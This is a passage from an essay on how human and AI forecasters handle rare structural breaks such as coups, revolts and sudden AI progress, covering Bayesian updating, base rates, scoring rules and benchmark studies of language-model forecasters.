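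Wheeler asked for a single answer rather than a probability, so the test doesn't show how sure each chatbot was. It does suggest that the chatbots got much of their accuracy from the polls and prices, in which case they would also repeat the errors in both. In Mississippi, where the forecasters all favoured Hyde-Smith and there was one recent poll, a chatbot relying on the same material would probably have favoured her too. Its probability would have mattered more than its choice of winner, because 30% for Colom, unlike 3%, would have been a useful warning. The companies behind the leading language-model forecasters do not appear to have published such probabilities for individual races before the vote.

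## Whether relying on base rates hides a coming break

Scott Colom called election forecasters a reflection of the past, and Warren Hatch of Good Judgment said much the same of machines. But every forecast has to start from the past. The complaint only identifies a fault if forecasters fail to move when the evidence changes, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the move they should make. If $p$ is the base rate, $L$ the likelihood ratio of a warning sign and $p'$ the probability once the sign has appeared, then

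$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = L \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

In a country that has been at peace for ten years, the chance that deadly violence begins next month is about 0.2%, or odds of 1 to 499. If a sign appears that is 20 times as common before an outbreak as in other months, the odds rise to 20 to 499, or just under 4%.

A forecaster who now says 4% is right, because about four of every 100 countries with the same history and the same sign will have an outbreak next month. When one of those four erupts, people will see the 4% forecast and conclude that the forecaster failed to see it coming, even though the estimate had risen twentyfold. Someone who said 50% for all 100 countries would look far-sighted in those four, but would have expected 50 outbreaks when only about four occurred.

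Starting from 0.2%, a forecaster needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 499 to reach even odds. Two independent signs with a ratio of 20 each would raise the probability to 44%. But signs of unrest are seldom independent. If a union calls a general strike and the police arrest its leaders, the arrests add little evidence beyond the strike call, because arrests tend to follow such calls. In most hard cases, then, even an ideal forecaster would think an outbreak unlikely a month before it came.

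### Mistakes that do hide a break

Some forecasts are too low because the forecaster reacts too little to a warning sign. Someone who treats the sign above as three times as common before an outbreak, instead of 20 times, will forecast 0.6% instead of about 4%. Across a thousand country-months with that sign, this forecaster would expect six outbreaks, but about 39 would happen. The outcome in a single country would not be enough to show which forecast was better.

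A forecaster can also update correctly on the evidence but start from the wrong reference class. If the right base rate was 2% and the forecaster started at 0.2%, the same sign raises the forecast to only 4% instead of 29%. Careful updating won't close that gap, because the evidence multiplies the odds by the same number from either starting point. Wolinsky and the market seem to have disagreed about Assad for this reason.

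Switching to a more dramatic reference class doesn't always improve a forecast. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes BLF, an AI forecaster that searches the web in up to ten steps and after each one records a probability with the evidence for and against. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, BLF started from a base rate of under 1% for successful attempts to rename places and gave a forecast of 5%. It raised this to 65% after finding President Trump's executive order and the changed label on Google Maps. At the last step it dropped to 28% because WorldAtlas uses fixed map images, which can take years to replace. The other four runs didn't account for this, and the average of all five was 57%. WorldAtlas did not make the change in time, so the base rate would have scored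 best.

The hardest mistake to avoid is using a base rate that has itself changed. Suppose a country had one coup attempt in 120 months and then three in six months. Anyone who assumes a constant rate will pool the record, which gives 4 attempts in 126 months, or 3.2% a month. Another forecaster had allowed a 1% chance that the monthly rate switched from 1% to 10% six months ago. Three months with an attempt and three without are far more likely at the higher rate:

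$$\frac{0.1^3 \times 0.9^3}{0.01^3 \times 0.99^3} \approx 751.$$

That likelihood ratio turns odds of 1 to 99 into 751 to 99, so the forecaster is now 88% sure of the switch. The forecast for next month is 88% of 10% plus 12% of 1%, or about 9%, which is nearly three times the pooled figure.

Reserving that 1% barely reduced accuracy in quiet times, because it raised the monthly forecast only from 1% to 1.09%. It also gave no useful warning of the first attempt. If attempts had come in each of the first two months after the switch, the forecast would have been 1.1% before the first, 1.8% before the second and 5.5% after it. To anticipate the first event, a forecaster needs other evidence that the process has changed, such as the weakening of Russia and Iran before Assad fell.

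The 9% forecast also depends on the forecaster having considered the right switch beforehand. A forecaster who had given that switch one chance in a thousand would now say 4.9%. One who had been certain that the rate was 1% would still say 1%, because no evidence can raise the switch's probability from zero. Giving the switch a 1% chance beforehand may be sensible for a country whose region has had a few dozen coups in recent history, but nobody knows what chance to give a kind of revolt that has never happened there.

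### The status quo in AI forecasters

Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters "put extra weight on the status quo outcome" because the world usually changes slowly.

Reminding a model to favor the status quo is sound advice for most tournament questions, two-thirds of which resolve to no. It becomes a mistake if the model has started from a base rate, because the base rate already reflects how slowly the world changes. Suppose a model correctly estimates that a government has a 20% chance of falling, then halves the odds to favor the status quo. Its forecast drops to 11%, and across many such governments it will predict only slightly more than half the falls that occur. The reminder may still help models that give dramatic headlines too much weight, as the older ones tested by Karkar and Chopra sometimes did.

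The strongest bots may work from different instructions. Metaculus entered 65 bots with this prompt in the spring 2026 bot tournament, and only one made the top 20 and none the top ten.

Among the 30 or so prize winners in Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey of bot makers, however, bots that rigorously calculated base rates tended to score better. The correlation was 0.38, which statistically accounted for about 14% of the differences in score. Keeping forecasts between a minimum and a maximum had a correlation of 0.48, which accounted for about 23%. The survey covered many features, so one or two correlations of this size could be due to chance. Bot makers who calculate base rates rigorously are probably careful about other things too, which may also have raised their scores.

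A minimum forecast can also hide a coming break. BLF doesn't let any single run submit a probability below 2%. In the peaceful country with a monthly risk of 0.2%, a sign with a likelihood ratio of ten raises the true risk to just under 2%. A forecaster with a 2% floor would give 2% both before and after the sign, so an official who checked the forecast every month would see no change. The floor does limit the damage to the forecaster's score if violence breaks out.

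### How language models respond to evidence

Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, tested whether models revise their forecasts enough when news arrives. They made 1,613 pairs, each matching a Metaculus question with a headline that appeared while the question was open. A model first gave a forecast as of the day the question opened, then another after being shown the headline. Yuan and colleagues compared the change with the change in the Metaculus crowd's forecast over the same period.

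The models often moved their forecasts in the same direction as the crowd, but by much less, and occasionally they moved them the wrong way. In an easier version, the researchers only asked whether the headline should raise the forecast, lower it or leave it unchanged. The best model agreed with the crowd 49% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. The larger models too often answered that the forecast should stay the same. When given the whole sequence of headlines instead of just the latest, they did worse and more often raised a forecast that the crowd had left unchanged.

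This looks like the slow updating that would hide a break, but it is weak evidence about today's leading forecasters. All six models were small open ones, with at most 8 billion parameters. In the main test they chose from a ten-step scale, so they could not move from 3% to 6%. They also saw only one headline, while the crowd could read everything published since the question opened. The models were scored on agreement with the crowd, which may itself have moved too little. Two days before Assad fell, Metaculus forecasters gave him a 70% chance of staying in power, and a model that matched them would have received a perfect score for agreement.

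Newer models do the arithmetic of updating a base rate on new evidence almost perfectly. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, gave models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash problems that stated a base rate and the accuracy of a test. In one combination, the base rate was 1%, and the test detected 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 10% of the others, so a flagged case had an 8.3% chance of being real. The models' direct answers to such problems were very close to correct. Older, smaller models could make mistakes when the numbers were embedded in a story. In a pilot with only four stories, GPT-4o mini was off by 11 percentage points on average.

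Jhang also tested for status quo bias. For 32 everyday decisions between two options, the models estimated how likely one option was to be better for the person involved. Randomly labelling an option as the current one had no confirmed effect in any model. A small effect is still possible, and favouring the current option in a personal decision is different from expecting a government to last, so the result is only weak evidence about political forecasts.

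Anyone forecasting a revolt has a harder task than the models in these problems, because nobody states the likelihood ratio. They have to judge it from news reports. Murphy tested whether a language model could do this, using Gemini 3 Flash. After each web search, the model rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen, and separately how typical they would be if it weren't. Murphy added 0.5 to each rating and took their ratio as the likelihood ratio, so ratings of 8 and 3 gave 2.4. The final probability $b_T$ then came from the starting probability $b_0$ by the rule

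$$\ln\frac{b_T}{1-b_T} = \ln\frac{b_0}{1-b_0} + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln L_t.$$

Here $L_t$ is the likelihood ratio from search $t$, and $\alpha$ is a discount for overlapping evidence, like the strike and the arrests above.

On 80 questions, the best version of this method reached a Brier Index of 65.7 (higher is better). Ignoring every search and keeping the starting probability gave 63.1, so the likelihood ratios helped only a little. The best version used $\alpha$ = 0.35, and one of the others did best with $\alpha$ = 0, which ignores the evidence. BLF's usual method, in which the model writes down a new probability after each search, reached 70.4. Murphy also tried asking the model for the likelihood ratio directly, but the answers were inflated and often in the wrong direction.

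This version of Bayes' rule would be especially slow to warn of a rare event. The ratings cap the likelihood ratio at 21, so with $\alpha$ at 0.35, one search can multiply the odds by at most 2.9. Raising a country's probability from 0.2% to above 4% would take three searches in a row with the most alarming result possible.

Jhang's and Murphy's results suggest that current models can update correctly when given a number for how strongly a sign predicts an event, but are poor at estimating that number themselves. People have the same difficulty with revolts, because there have been too few to compare how often a social media ban is followed by a revolt with how often it isn't.

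Models can also give too much weight to the latest information. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes a test in which models forecast series of numbers that drift back towards an average at a fixed rate. If half of any gap disappears at each step and the last number was 10 above average, the best forecast for the next is 5 above. Large models came close to the best forecasts. Smaller ones expected too much of the gap to persist, as people had in an earlier experiment. They gave the long-run average too little weight, which is the opposite of relying too heavily on a base rate. The rate never changed within a series, so the test can't show whether the large models would notice a structural break.

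*OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026), a study of optimism, also found large reactions. It asked 16 models about 60 situations, such as whether a student would pass an exam. Each model gave the probability of the good outcome and, separately, of the bad one. One extra sentence of good or bad news changed GPT-5.4's estimates by about 20 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by about 26. The models did respond to new information, but the situations had no correct answers, so we can't say whether changes that large were excessive.

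The study's finding that 14 of the 16 models are optimists is less secure. Its score is the sum of a model's two answers, minus 100. A model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure scores −15, which counts as pessimism. One that gives 90% and 10% to something with even odds scores zero, although it is too optimistic. A positive score shows that a model gives too much probability, on average, to whichever outcome the question names. GPT-5.4's two answers added up to about 110%. If the same happens with political questions, it would give a government a higher chance of falling when asked whether it will fall than when asked whether it will survive. Only two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, gave too little probability to the named outcome.

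The discrepancy disappeared when the question stated a base rate, because every model then repeated that number. This is a reason to give a forecasting system the base rate, but the result doesn't show that a model would move away from it at the right time.

### What AI adds to prices and past frequencies

To test whether AI forecasters do more than repeat known odds, Murphy compared them with a baseline that used no language model. The baseline answered 400 ForecastBench questions from October and November 2025. For the half that came from prediction markets and forecasting sites, it gave the current price or crowd forecast, and for the half generated from data series, it gave the past frequency for that type of question.

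BLF beat the baseline's Brier Index of 69.9 by 3.4 points, more than chance would explain. None of the three leading systems in the comparison did significantly better than the baseline overall. Cassi and Grok 4.20 were slightly ahead of it, and the smaller Foresight-32B was slightly behind. But BLF had an advantage because Murphy ran it after the answers were known. Its searches were limited to older pages, but in an audit, about 1.5% of the results it received were judged to contain later information.

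The gains came mainly on the questions from data series, where BLF beat the past frequency by 4.5 points and Grok beat it by 4.7. On the market questions, BLF led the market by 2.3 points, which could be chance. BLF was level with the market on the October questions and five points ahead on the November ones, so the lead may rest on a few answers. AI systems can therefore improve on a base rate alone, at least on questions about things like share prices and monthly counts of violence. It is much less certain that they improve on a crowd that has also read the news, and most questions about governments are market questions.

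Dominus's August 2026 analysis covers far more forecasts. Of 527 ForecastBench entries, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. A few of that many entries would beat the market by luck, and none scored significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. Only Cassi and the superforecasters came close, with average Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the 442, because forecasters saw a price from when the questions were prepared, while Dominus compared them with the price ten days later, when forecasts were due. Some may have lost only because the later price reflected information they didn't have. But ForecastBench's own baseline models did worse than even the old price. Their Brier Index was 51.5 without that price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have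 scored 70.9.

Half of the market questions had a price within five points of 0 or 100%. Forecasters did better against the market when the price was close to 50% than when it was close to 0 or 100%. Markets will usually price an unexpected revolt or coup near zero. People and AI systems that depart from such a price mostly score worse, so anyone who wants a good average score learns to stay close to it.

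### Bots that moved further than the Pros

Human forecasters also rely on the past. One of the largest disagreements between the bots and the human Pros in Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* was over whether youth unemployment in China, which had jumped in July 2024, would exceed 18% in August. The Pros gave this a 6% chance because youth unemployment had usually fallen at that time of year. The bots gave it 62%, and the rate did exceed 18%. Under the tournament's head-to-head scoring, the bots would score 234 points for those two forecasts, although they lost to the Pros by 11.3 points per question that season.

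One bot's forecast was better than the Pros' partly because of a factual error. Its reasoning was that the rate would probably "remain" above 18%, but the official figure for July was 17.1%.

Missing information also helped the bots on a question about their own performance. Metaculus asked whether one of its bots would finish in the top 100 of a forecasting contest in early 2025. The Pros looked up the standings, found the bots at 277th and 299th, and put the probability at 0.7%. The bots couldn't find the standings and forecast 81% on the assumption that AI was getting better. A bot did finish in the top 100. The Pros had better information but drew too strong a conclusion from it, because an early ranking in a contest is a poor reference class for the final one.

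In another case, the bots forecast more accurately by sticking to the status quo. Elon Musk did not attend the 2025 Super Bowl. The Pros had given him a 78% chance of attending, because he had gone in the two previous years and was often seen with Trump. The bots found no report that he planned to go and gave him a 20% chance.

Metaculus picked these questions because the gaps were so large, so they can't show who is better at anticipating change. They show that skilled people can stick to a past pattern more firmly than a crude bot, and that "the status quo" can mean several things. In the unemployment question, it could mean that July's high rate would last or that the usual autumn decline would come, so a forecaster told to favour the status quo could predict either.

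### The speed of AI progress

People and language models can also rely too heavily on the same past patterns. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared language models' forecasting errors with those that human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed. The two patterns of error had a correlation of 0.87 across categories of question. The paper attributes this to the models having learned from the same news and commentary that had shaped the human forecasts. If so, a person who checks a forecast with a language model may have their own mistake confirmed. But a correlation across broad categories doesn't show that people and models will miss the same coup.

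They did both miss the same break in AI, on the Millennium Prize problem that Alexander uses as an example. Both had put the chance of AI finding a solution in 2026 at 5%, but OpenAI announced on 8 September that its agents had found a proof, according to Chivers (2026), in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*.

The 5% forecast for the rest of 2026 was reasonable by past standards, but the base rate had stopped applying because it came from a time when only people were working on the problems. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 26 years since the list appeared, or about 4% a year. The forecast was already more than double that rate, allowing for the part of the year that had passed.

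Other forecasters had made larger errors. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd himself had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. He had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% a year early and 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July.

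Todd blames much of his error on a changed trend. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last. His forecasts often fell about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster pace continued. The coup forecaster who pooled the whole record and said 3.2% made a similar compromise between 1% and 10%. A halfway forecast can be reasonable, because it gives the smallest expected squared error if both trends are equally likely, even though it is almost certain to be wrong.

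The researcher Ajeya Cotra faced the same choice in January 2026. The best AI model then succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a human expert around five hours. The long-run trend implied that this task length would reach a little under 20 hours by the end of the year, but Cotra forecast 24 hours in case the recent faster pace was real. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that a new model was already at about 12 hours some weeks later, and that the forecast now looked much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

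Some forecasts of AI progress were accurate or too fast. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath and close on most other tests. The only large underestimate was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, AI 2027, and later revised this to about 75%.

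The forecasting misses of 2026 are also less independent than their number suggests. A single acceleration in AI progress raises test scores, revenue and mathematical results together, just as one national polling error produces upsets in many states. Alexander notes that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. Even so, the best human forecasters and the best AI systems had the same public evidence of a faster trend, and both adjusted their forecasts too little.

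People who forecast AI progress can check their forecasts often, because new models come out every few weeks. Todd says his forecasts became more accurate once he accepted the faster trend at the end of 2025. But a country's risk of revolt can rise just as sharply and produce no events to count for years. By the time forecasters have three events in six months to learn from, the first break has already happened.

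## How blindness to breaks could be measured

A tournament could reveal which forecasters anticipate the first break, but their average scores would barely differ. Suppose it has 1,000 questions on whether a given country will have a coup attempt in the next three months, and ten resolve to yes. Forecaster A gives 1% every time. Forecaster B gives 20% on 40 questions and 0.2% on the other 960, and eight of the ten attempts are among the 40.

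Both forecasters are well calibrated, but only B's forecasts help anyone decide where to look. An embassy desk that watched B's 40 cases would be ready for eight out of ten attempts. Yet A's average Brier score is 0.0099 and B's is 0.0084, a gap of only 0.0015. The superforecasters' lead over the best AI systems on ForecastBench in January 2026 was eleven times as large. The log scores differ more, at 0.056 for A and 0.034 for B.

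A gap that small is easily lost in luck. If $d$ is the average difference between two forecasters' scores and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference from question to question, the number of independent questions needed is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s^2}{d^2}.$$

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For the Brier scores of A and B, $d$ is 0.0015 and $s$ is 0.0312, so $n$ is about 3,400. For the log score, $n$ is about 1,300. FutureEval's shared set in spring 2026 had 99 questions. With 99 coup questions like those A and B forecast, there is a 37% chance that no coup attempt happens, in which case A would almost certainly win.

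Blindness to breaks is even harder to measure when rare events are mixed with ordinary questions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 even-odds questions and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but knows nothing about the even-odds questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster with no insight into the rare events who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the even-odds questions gets about 0.10, which is better because lower Brier scores are better.

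### The forecaster's dilemma

Scoring only the ten coup attempts and leaving out the 990 quiet questions would make Forecaster C look skilled, even though C says 50% every time and knows nothing about any country.

| Forecaster | Brier, all 1,000 | Log, all 1,000 | Brier, the ten events | Log, the ten events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 1% | 0.0099 | 0.056 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| B: 20% on 40, 0.2% on the rest | 0.0084 | 0.034 | 0.71 | 2.53 |
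| C: always 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

C is by far the worst forecaster over all the questions but does far better than the others on the ten events. Someone who always said 100% would do even better on those events. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows the same reversal with 10,000 simulated outcomes. One forecaster made the best possible use of the available information, and another added a large constant to each of those forecasts. The second forecaster's mean squared error was ten times as high overall but lower on the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12).

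The public usually judges forecasters only after a disaster, when people ask who saw it coming. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists of failing to warn the public before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted them in 2015.

Counting the events more heavily, instead of dropping the rest, doesn't solve the problem. If each event counts $w$ times as much as a non-event and a forecaster believes the true chance is $q$, the forecast with the best expected score is no longer $q$ but

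$$\frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}.$$

With $w$ at 100 and $q$ at 1%, that comes to just over 50%. A scorer who weighted coups a hundredfold would give honest forecasters an incentive to behave like C.

The tests of EMBERS on unexpectedly large protests and of language models on the Iran war both have this flaw, because the researchers chose the cases by their outcome.

Evaluators can safely select questions by anything known beforehand, including the forecasts themselves. Lerch and colleagues recommend grouping by forecast for this reason. Eight attempts in the 40 cases where B forecast 20% are fair evidence that B's 20% forecasts are well calibrated.

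### Scores that give breaks more weight

One remedy is for the organisers to choose a set of hard cases in advance, such as every country with no conflict deaths for ten years. C would score very badly on this set because few of the cases would end in a break. The weakness of the test is that events are rare. At Mueller and Rauh's rate of 0.2% a month, it would take 17,000 country-months to observe 34 onsets, the same number of events as 3,400 coup questions would contain. With a hundred such countries, that is about 14 years.

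A skill score compares a forecaster with a simple reference, usually the base rate:

$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{forecaster's average score}}{\text{reference's average score}}.$$

Against a reference forecast of 1% for every question, B's skill is 15% by the Brier score and 39% by the log score, while A's is zero. Using a reference keeps a low average score on quiet questions from being mistaken for skill, but the result depends on which reference is used. If the organisers had used a base rate of 5%, A would have a Brier skill of 14% even though it cannot tell one country from another. After a structural break, the historical rate may be just as far off, and a forecaster could then beat it without any foresight about particular countries.

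Precision and recall treat forecasts as alarms. If any forecast above 10% counts as an alarm, B's recall is 80%, because its alarms cover eight of the ten attempts, and its precision is 20%, because eight of its 40 alarms were right. C has a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%. A raises no alarms. Officials can easily use these numbers, but they depend on the cut-off and treat a forecast of 11% the same as one of 90%.

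The usefulness of a good forecaster's alarms also depends on how rare the event is. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, sketched rough curves for superforecasters and ordinary forecasters on tournament questions. To catch half of all events, superforecasters would raise alarms on 16% of the non-events and ordinary forecasters on 31%. If the same rates held for the 1,000 coup questions, each group would catch five attempts, but the superforecasters would raise about 158 false alarms and the ordinary forecasters about 307. The superforecasters' alarms would be about twice as likely to be correct, though 97% of them would still be false.

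Many measures built on hits and false alarms become unstable as events get rarer. Tetlock and colleagues point to the extremal dependence index as a sturdier one. With $H$ for the share of events that got an alarm and $F$ for the share of non-events that got one, it is

$$\frac{\ln F - \ln H}{\ln F + \ln H}.$$

The index is 0 when alarms are no better than chance and approaches 1 as they improve. B scores 0.88, compared with 0.45 for the superforecasters' curve and 0.26 for the ordinary forecasters'. However, because there are only ten events, a single extra hit would noticeably change B's result.

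When the forecast is a range of numbers, such as next year's deaths in a conflict, it is possible to emphasise the extremes without rewarding exaggeration. Lerch and colleagues describe a threshold-weighted score,

$$\int w(z)\,\bigl(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\bigr)^2\,dz,$$

where $y$ is the actual number, $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of at most $z$ deaths, and the bracketed $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if deaths stayed at or below $z$ and 0 otherwise. If the weight $w(z)$ is zero below 1,000 deaths and one above, the score adds up the Brier scores for every question of the form "will deaths exceed this number?" from 1,000 upwards. A forecaster who predicts carnage in a country that stays calm pays for it, because the quiet cases still count. In the simulation, this score put the exaggerator back in last place.

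A weighted score doesn't get more information out of the same few disasters. When Lerch and colleagues measured how often a statistical test picked out the better of two forecasts, the ordinary log score usually did at least as well as the weighted scores, and it did much better for extreme thresholds. The theoretical reason is that when one of the two forecasts is exactly right, no test can beat one that compares the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcome, and the log score comes very close to doing that. This is also why the log score needed far fewer coup questions than the Brier score to separate A from B.

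### Change and speed

For the first VIEWS competition, which asked for changes in the number of deaths, the organisers designed a score called TADDA. Write $y$ for the actual change in the logarithm of deaths (plus one, so that zero deaths causes no trouble) and $\hat y$ for the forecast change. Then

$$\text{TADDA} = |\hat y - y| + \text{penalty}.$$

The penalty applies only when the forecast and actual changes are in opposite directions and both exceed a tolerance of 0.048, or about 5%. The penalty equals the size of the forecast change minus the tolerance.

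The TADDA score discourages forecasters from predicting change. Suppose 20 people died last month, and there is a 60% chance that the number will rise to 40 and a 40% chance that it will fall to 10. A forecaster who predicts 40, the likelier outcome, can expect a score of 0.77, where lower is better. One who predicts no change can expect 0.66. The forecast with the best expected score is a rise of just under 5%, to about 21 deaths, even though the only possible outcomes are 10 and 40.

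Bracher, Rüter and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* that this affected the competition. No entry beat the no-change forecast on TADDA, and most entrants had built their models to minimise squared error instead. For African countries in 2017–2019, the combined VIEWS forecast did slightly worse than no change on TADDA (0.385 against 0.374) but much better on squared error (0.559 against 0.800). A crude forecast based on each country's past nine months, adjusted to suit TADDA, did better than both on that measure, at 0.363. The models therefore did poorly against "no change" partly because of how they were scored. Their success on squared error doesn't establish that they could forecast onsets, because it also includes changes in wars already under way.

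Measuring how quickly a model revises its forecasts requires a different design. Yuan and colleagues used Metaculus comments to date new evidence, looking for a related news article from the week before each comment. They judged a model's revision against the crowd's rather than the final outcome, because scoring against the outcome would penalize a model for being reasonably unsure when the news broke.

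Averaging a forecaster's daily scores after a warning sign avoids using the crowd as a benchmark, since the crowd may also be slow to react. Suppose that when rebels take a country's second city, the right forecast for the government's fall is 30% for the next month. One forecaster moves from 5% to 30% on the first day and another only after ten days. The slower forecaster's expected Brier score is worse by 0.0625 on each of those ten days, or by 0.021 averaged over the month. It would take about 105 independent episodes to tell the two apart, far fewer than the 3,400 questions needed for A and B. The organisers would have to define the sign in advance and include every occasion on which it appeared, or the test would reward forecasters who overreact. They should also count each episode once, since thirty daily forecasts about one government share a single outcome.

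### Models that already know the answer

Testing language models on the hundreds of coups and revolts in history would provide a larger sample, but the models' training data includes how those events ended. Some researchers instruct a model to disregard later information, for example by telling it to use only what people knew before 2023.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave that instruction to nine models, using 477 questions from Metaculus tournaments. Some questions had resolved before any of the models finished training, and the rest resolved after all of them had. If the instruction worked, the models should have done equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap in performance. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage that models learn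 the results thoroughly.

The later questions might have been harder. To check, the researchers looked at questions from the end of 2024, which fell within DeepSeek-V3.2's training period but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, with a Brier score of 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204. On questions that neither could have seen, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead, so DeepSeek's advantage probably came from knowing the answers.

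Reading a model's explanation doesn't reveal the problem either, because over 98% of the written reasoning didn't mention anything after the cut-off date. Models trained to reason at length had the tidiest explanations but the largest remaining gap (0.097, compared with 0.067 for the others).

A test can give away the answer even to a model that stopped training before the event. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to dates before December 2018 and got prominent pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which few people outside China had heard of then. The search engine's ranking reflected what became important later. The researchers also found the question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a benchmark that included only questions resolved by January 2024. A "no" could not have been known until 2036, so the answer had to be yes. At least 3.8%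 of that benchmark's questions had resolved early in this way.

A fair test on past revolts would need a model that finished training well before the revolt and a news archive frozen at the time. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months, because companies' published training dates aren't reliable. We can learn something about old models this way, but very little has happened since the newest ones were trained, so they have to be tested on questions about the future.

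### Writing thousands of questions

Language models can now write 3,400 good questions about the future, which people can't easily do. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes how language models used 2,500 pieces of text, mostly news articles, and web searches to propose 14,073 questions in about a week. Other language models threw out questions that were vague, trivial or impossible to check, leaving 1,499. Months later, other models looked up the answers. An expert checked 100 of the questions and found that three should have been void, compared with about 8% of questions on Metaculus, and that the models had resolved four wrongly.

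This is impressive, but the method would need changes to measure blindness to breaks. Only 29 of the 1,499 questions were about elections and votes. A system that starts from the news will overlook quiet countries, as human question writers do. A filter against trivial questions may also reject "Will Madagascar's president lose power by December?" in a quiet September. Asking the same question about every country avoids both problems.

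Errors in the answers are a bigger threat. One of the 100 checked questions had a "yes" that should have been "no". If the same error affected 1% of questions where no coup happened, a set of 1,000 coup questions would contain about ten false coups alongside the ten real ones, and the scores would be too unreliable to use. People would have to check all of the roughly 20 "yes" answers, which would take only about four hours at the 13 minutes per question that manual checking took. Coups the machine had missed would be harder to find, but people could find most of them by comparing the answers with an independent list of coups.

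Adding questions also helps less when their outcomes are related, and one revolt can set off others, as happened in the Arab Spring. If questions come in regional groups of ten, and the differences between two forecasters' scores have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of $1 + 9 \times 0.1 = 1.9$, from 3,400 to about 6,400.

### Replaying an artificial world

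The Forecasting Research Institute has tried to overcome the shortage of events by using simulated worlds that can be run more than once. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) began in June with Freeciv, a free strategy game in which several civilisations, all controlled by computer players, build cities, trade and fight. A forecaster reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns.

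In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a larger study under the same title. They played eight games to turn 60 and then continued each one 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a city falls in 20 of the 1,000 continuations, the true chance was about 2%. Forecasts can then be scored by their squared difference from the true chance, which removes most of the luck. If A and B had made their coup forecasts in such a world, the gap of 0.0015 between them would be visible in the first 1,000 questions. The researchers could also select rare events by their true probability, before drawing any outcome, and so avoid the forecaster's dilemma.

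In tests, 24 language models overestimated the chance of rare events rather than overlooking them. In the strategy game Freeciv, events with an average true chance of 2% received average forecasts of 13% to 34%, depending on the model. In Micropolis, a city-building game with fires, floods and plane crashes, the true average was 1.5% and the models' forecasts averaged 5% to 30%. More capable models exaggerated less in Micropolis. There, 16 of the 24 models beat a base rate taken from other cities in the same game, but only nine beat the equivalent base rate in Freeciv.

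These models weren't good at spotting danger. On Freeciv events with true chances between 5% and 95%, their forecasts were too low on average and had a correlation of only 0.19 with the true chances, compared with 0.47 for the base rate. The models that did best on rare events were mostly those that gave every event a low probability. The models also underestimated large changes over long periods. Quantities such as a civilisation's number of cities should exceed a forecast's upper quartile a quarter of the time, but 150 turns ahead they exceeded it 56% of the time. The researchers found the same error in forecasts of historical measles outbreaks in the United States, which suggests that it isn't limited to games.

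Replays also show how much a forecast should change in response to new information, which Yuan and colleagues could only approximate with the crowd. After a first forecast, the researchers revealed one true fact about the following turns and asked for another. When the fact shifted the true chance by more than five percentage points, the models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86% to 94% of the time. But they misjudged how far to move so often that the second forecasts were on average no more accurate than the first. This fits the earlier evidence that language models can tell which direction a warning sign should move a forecast but are poor at judging how far.

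The results may be unfair to the best systems. Lee and colleagues ran the models at their lowest reasoning settings where possible. The true chances also reflect the complete state of the game, while a forecaster sees only a report. There are almost no human results for comparison. In the June study, ten people answered 24 questions and did about as well as someone who gave every possible answer the same probability.

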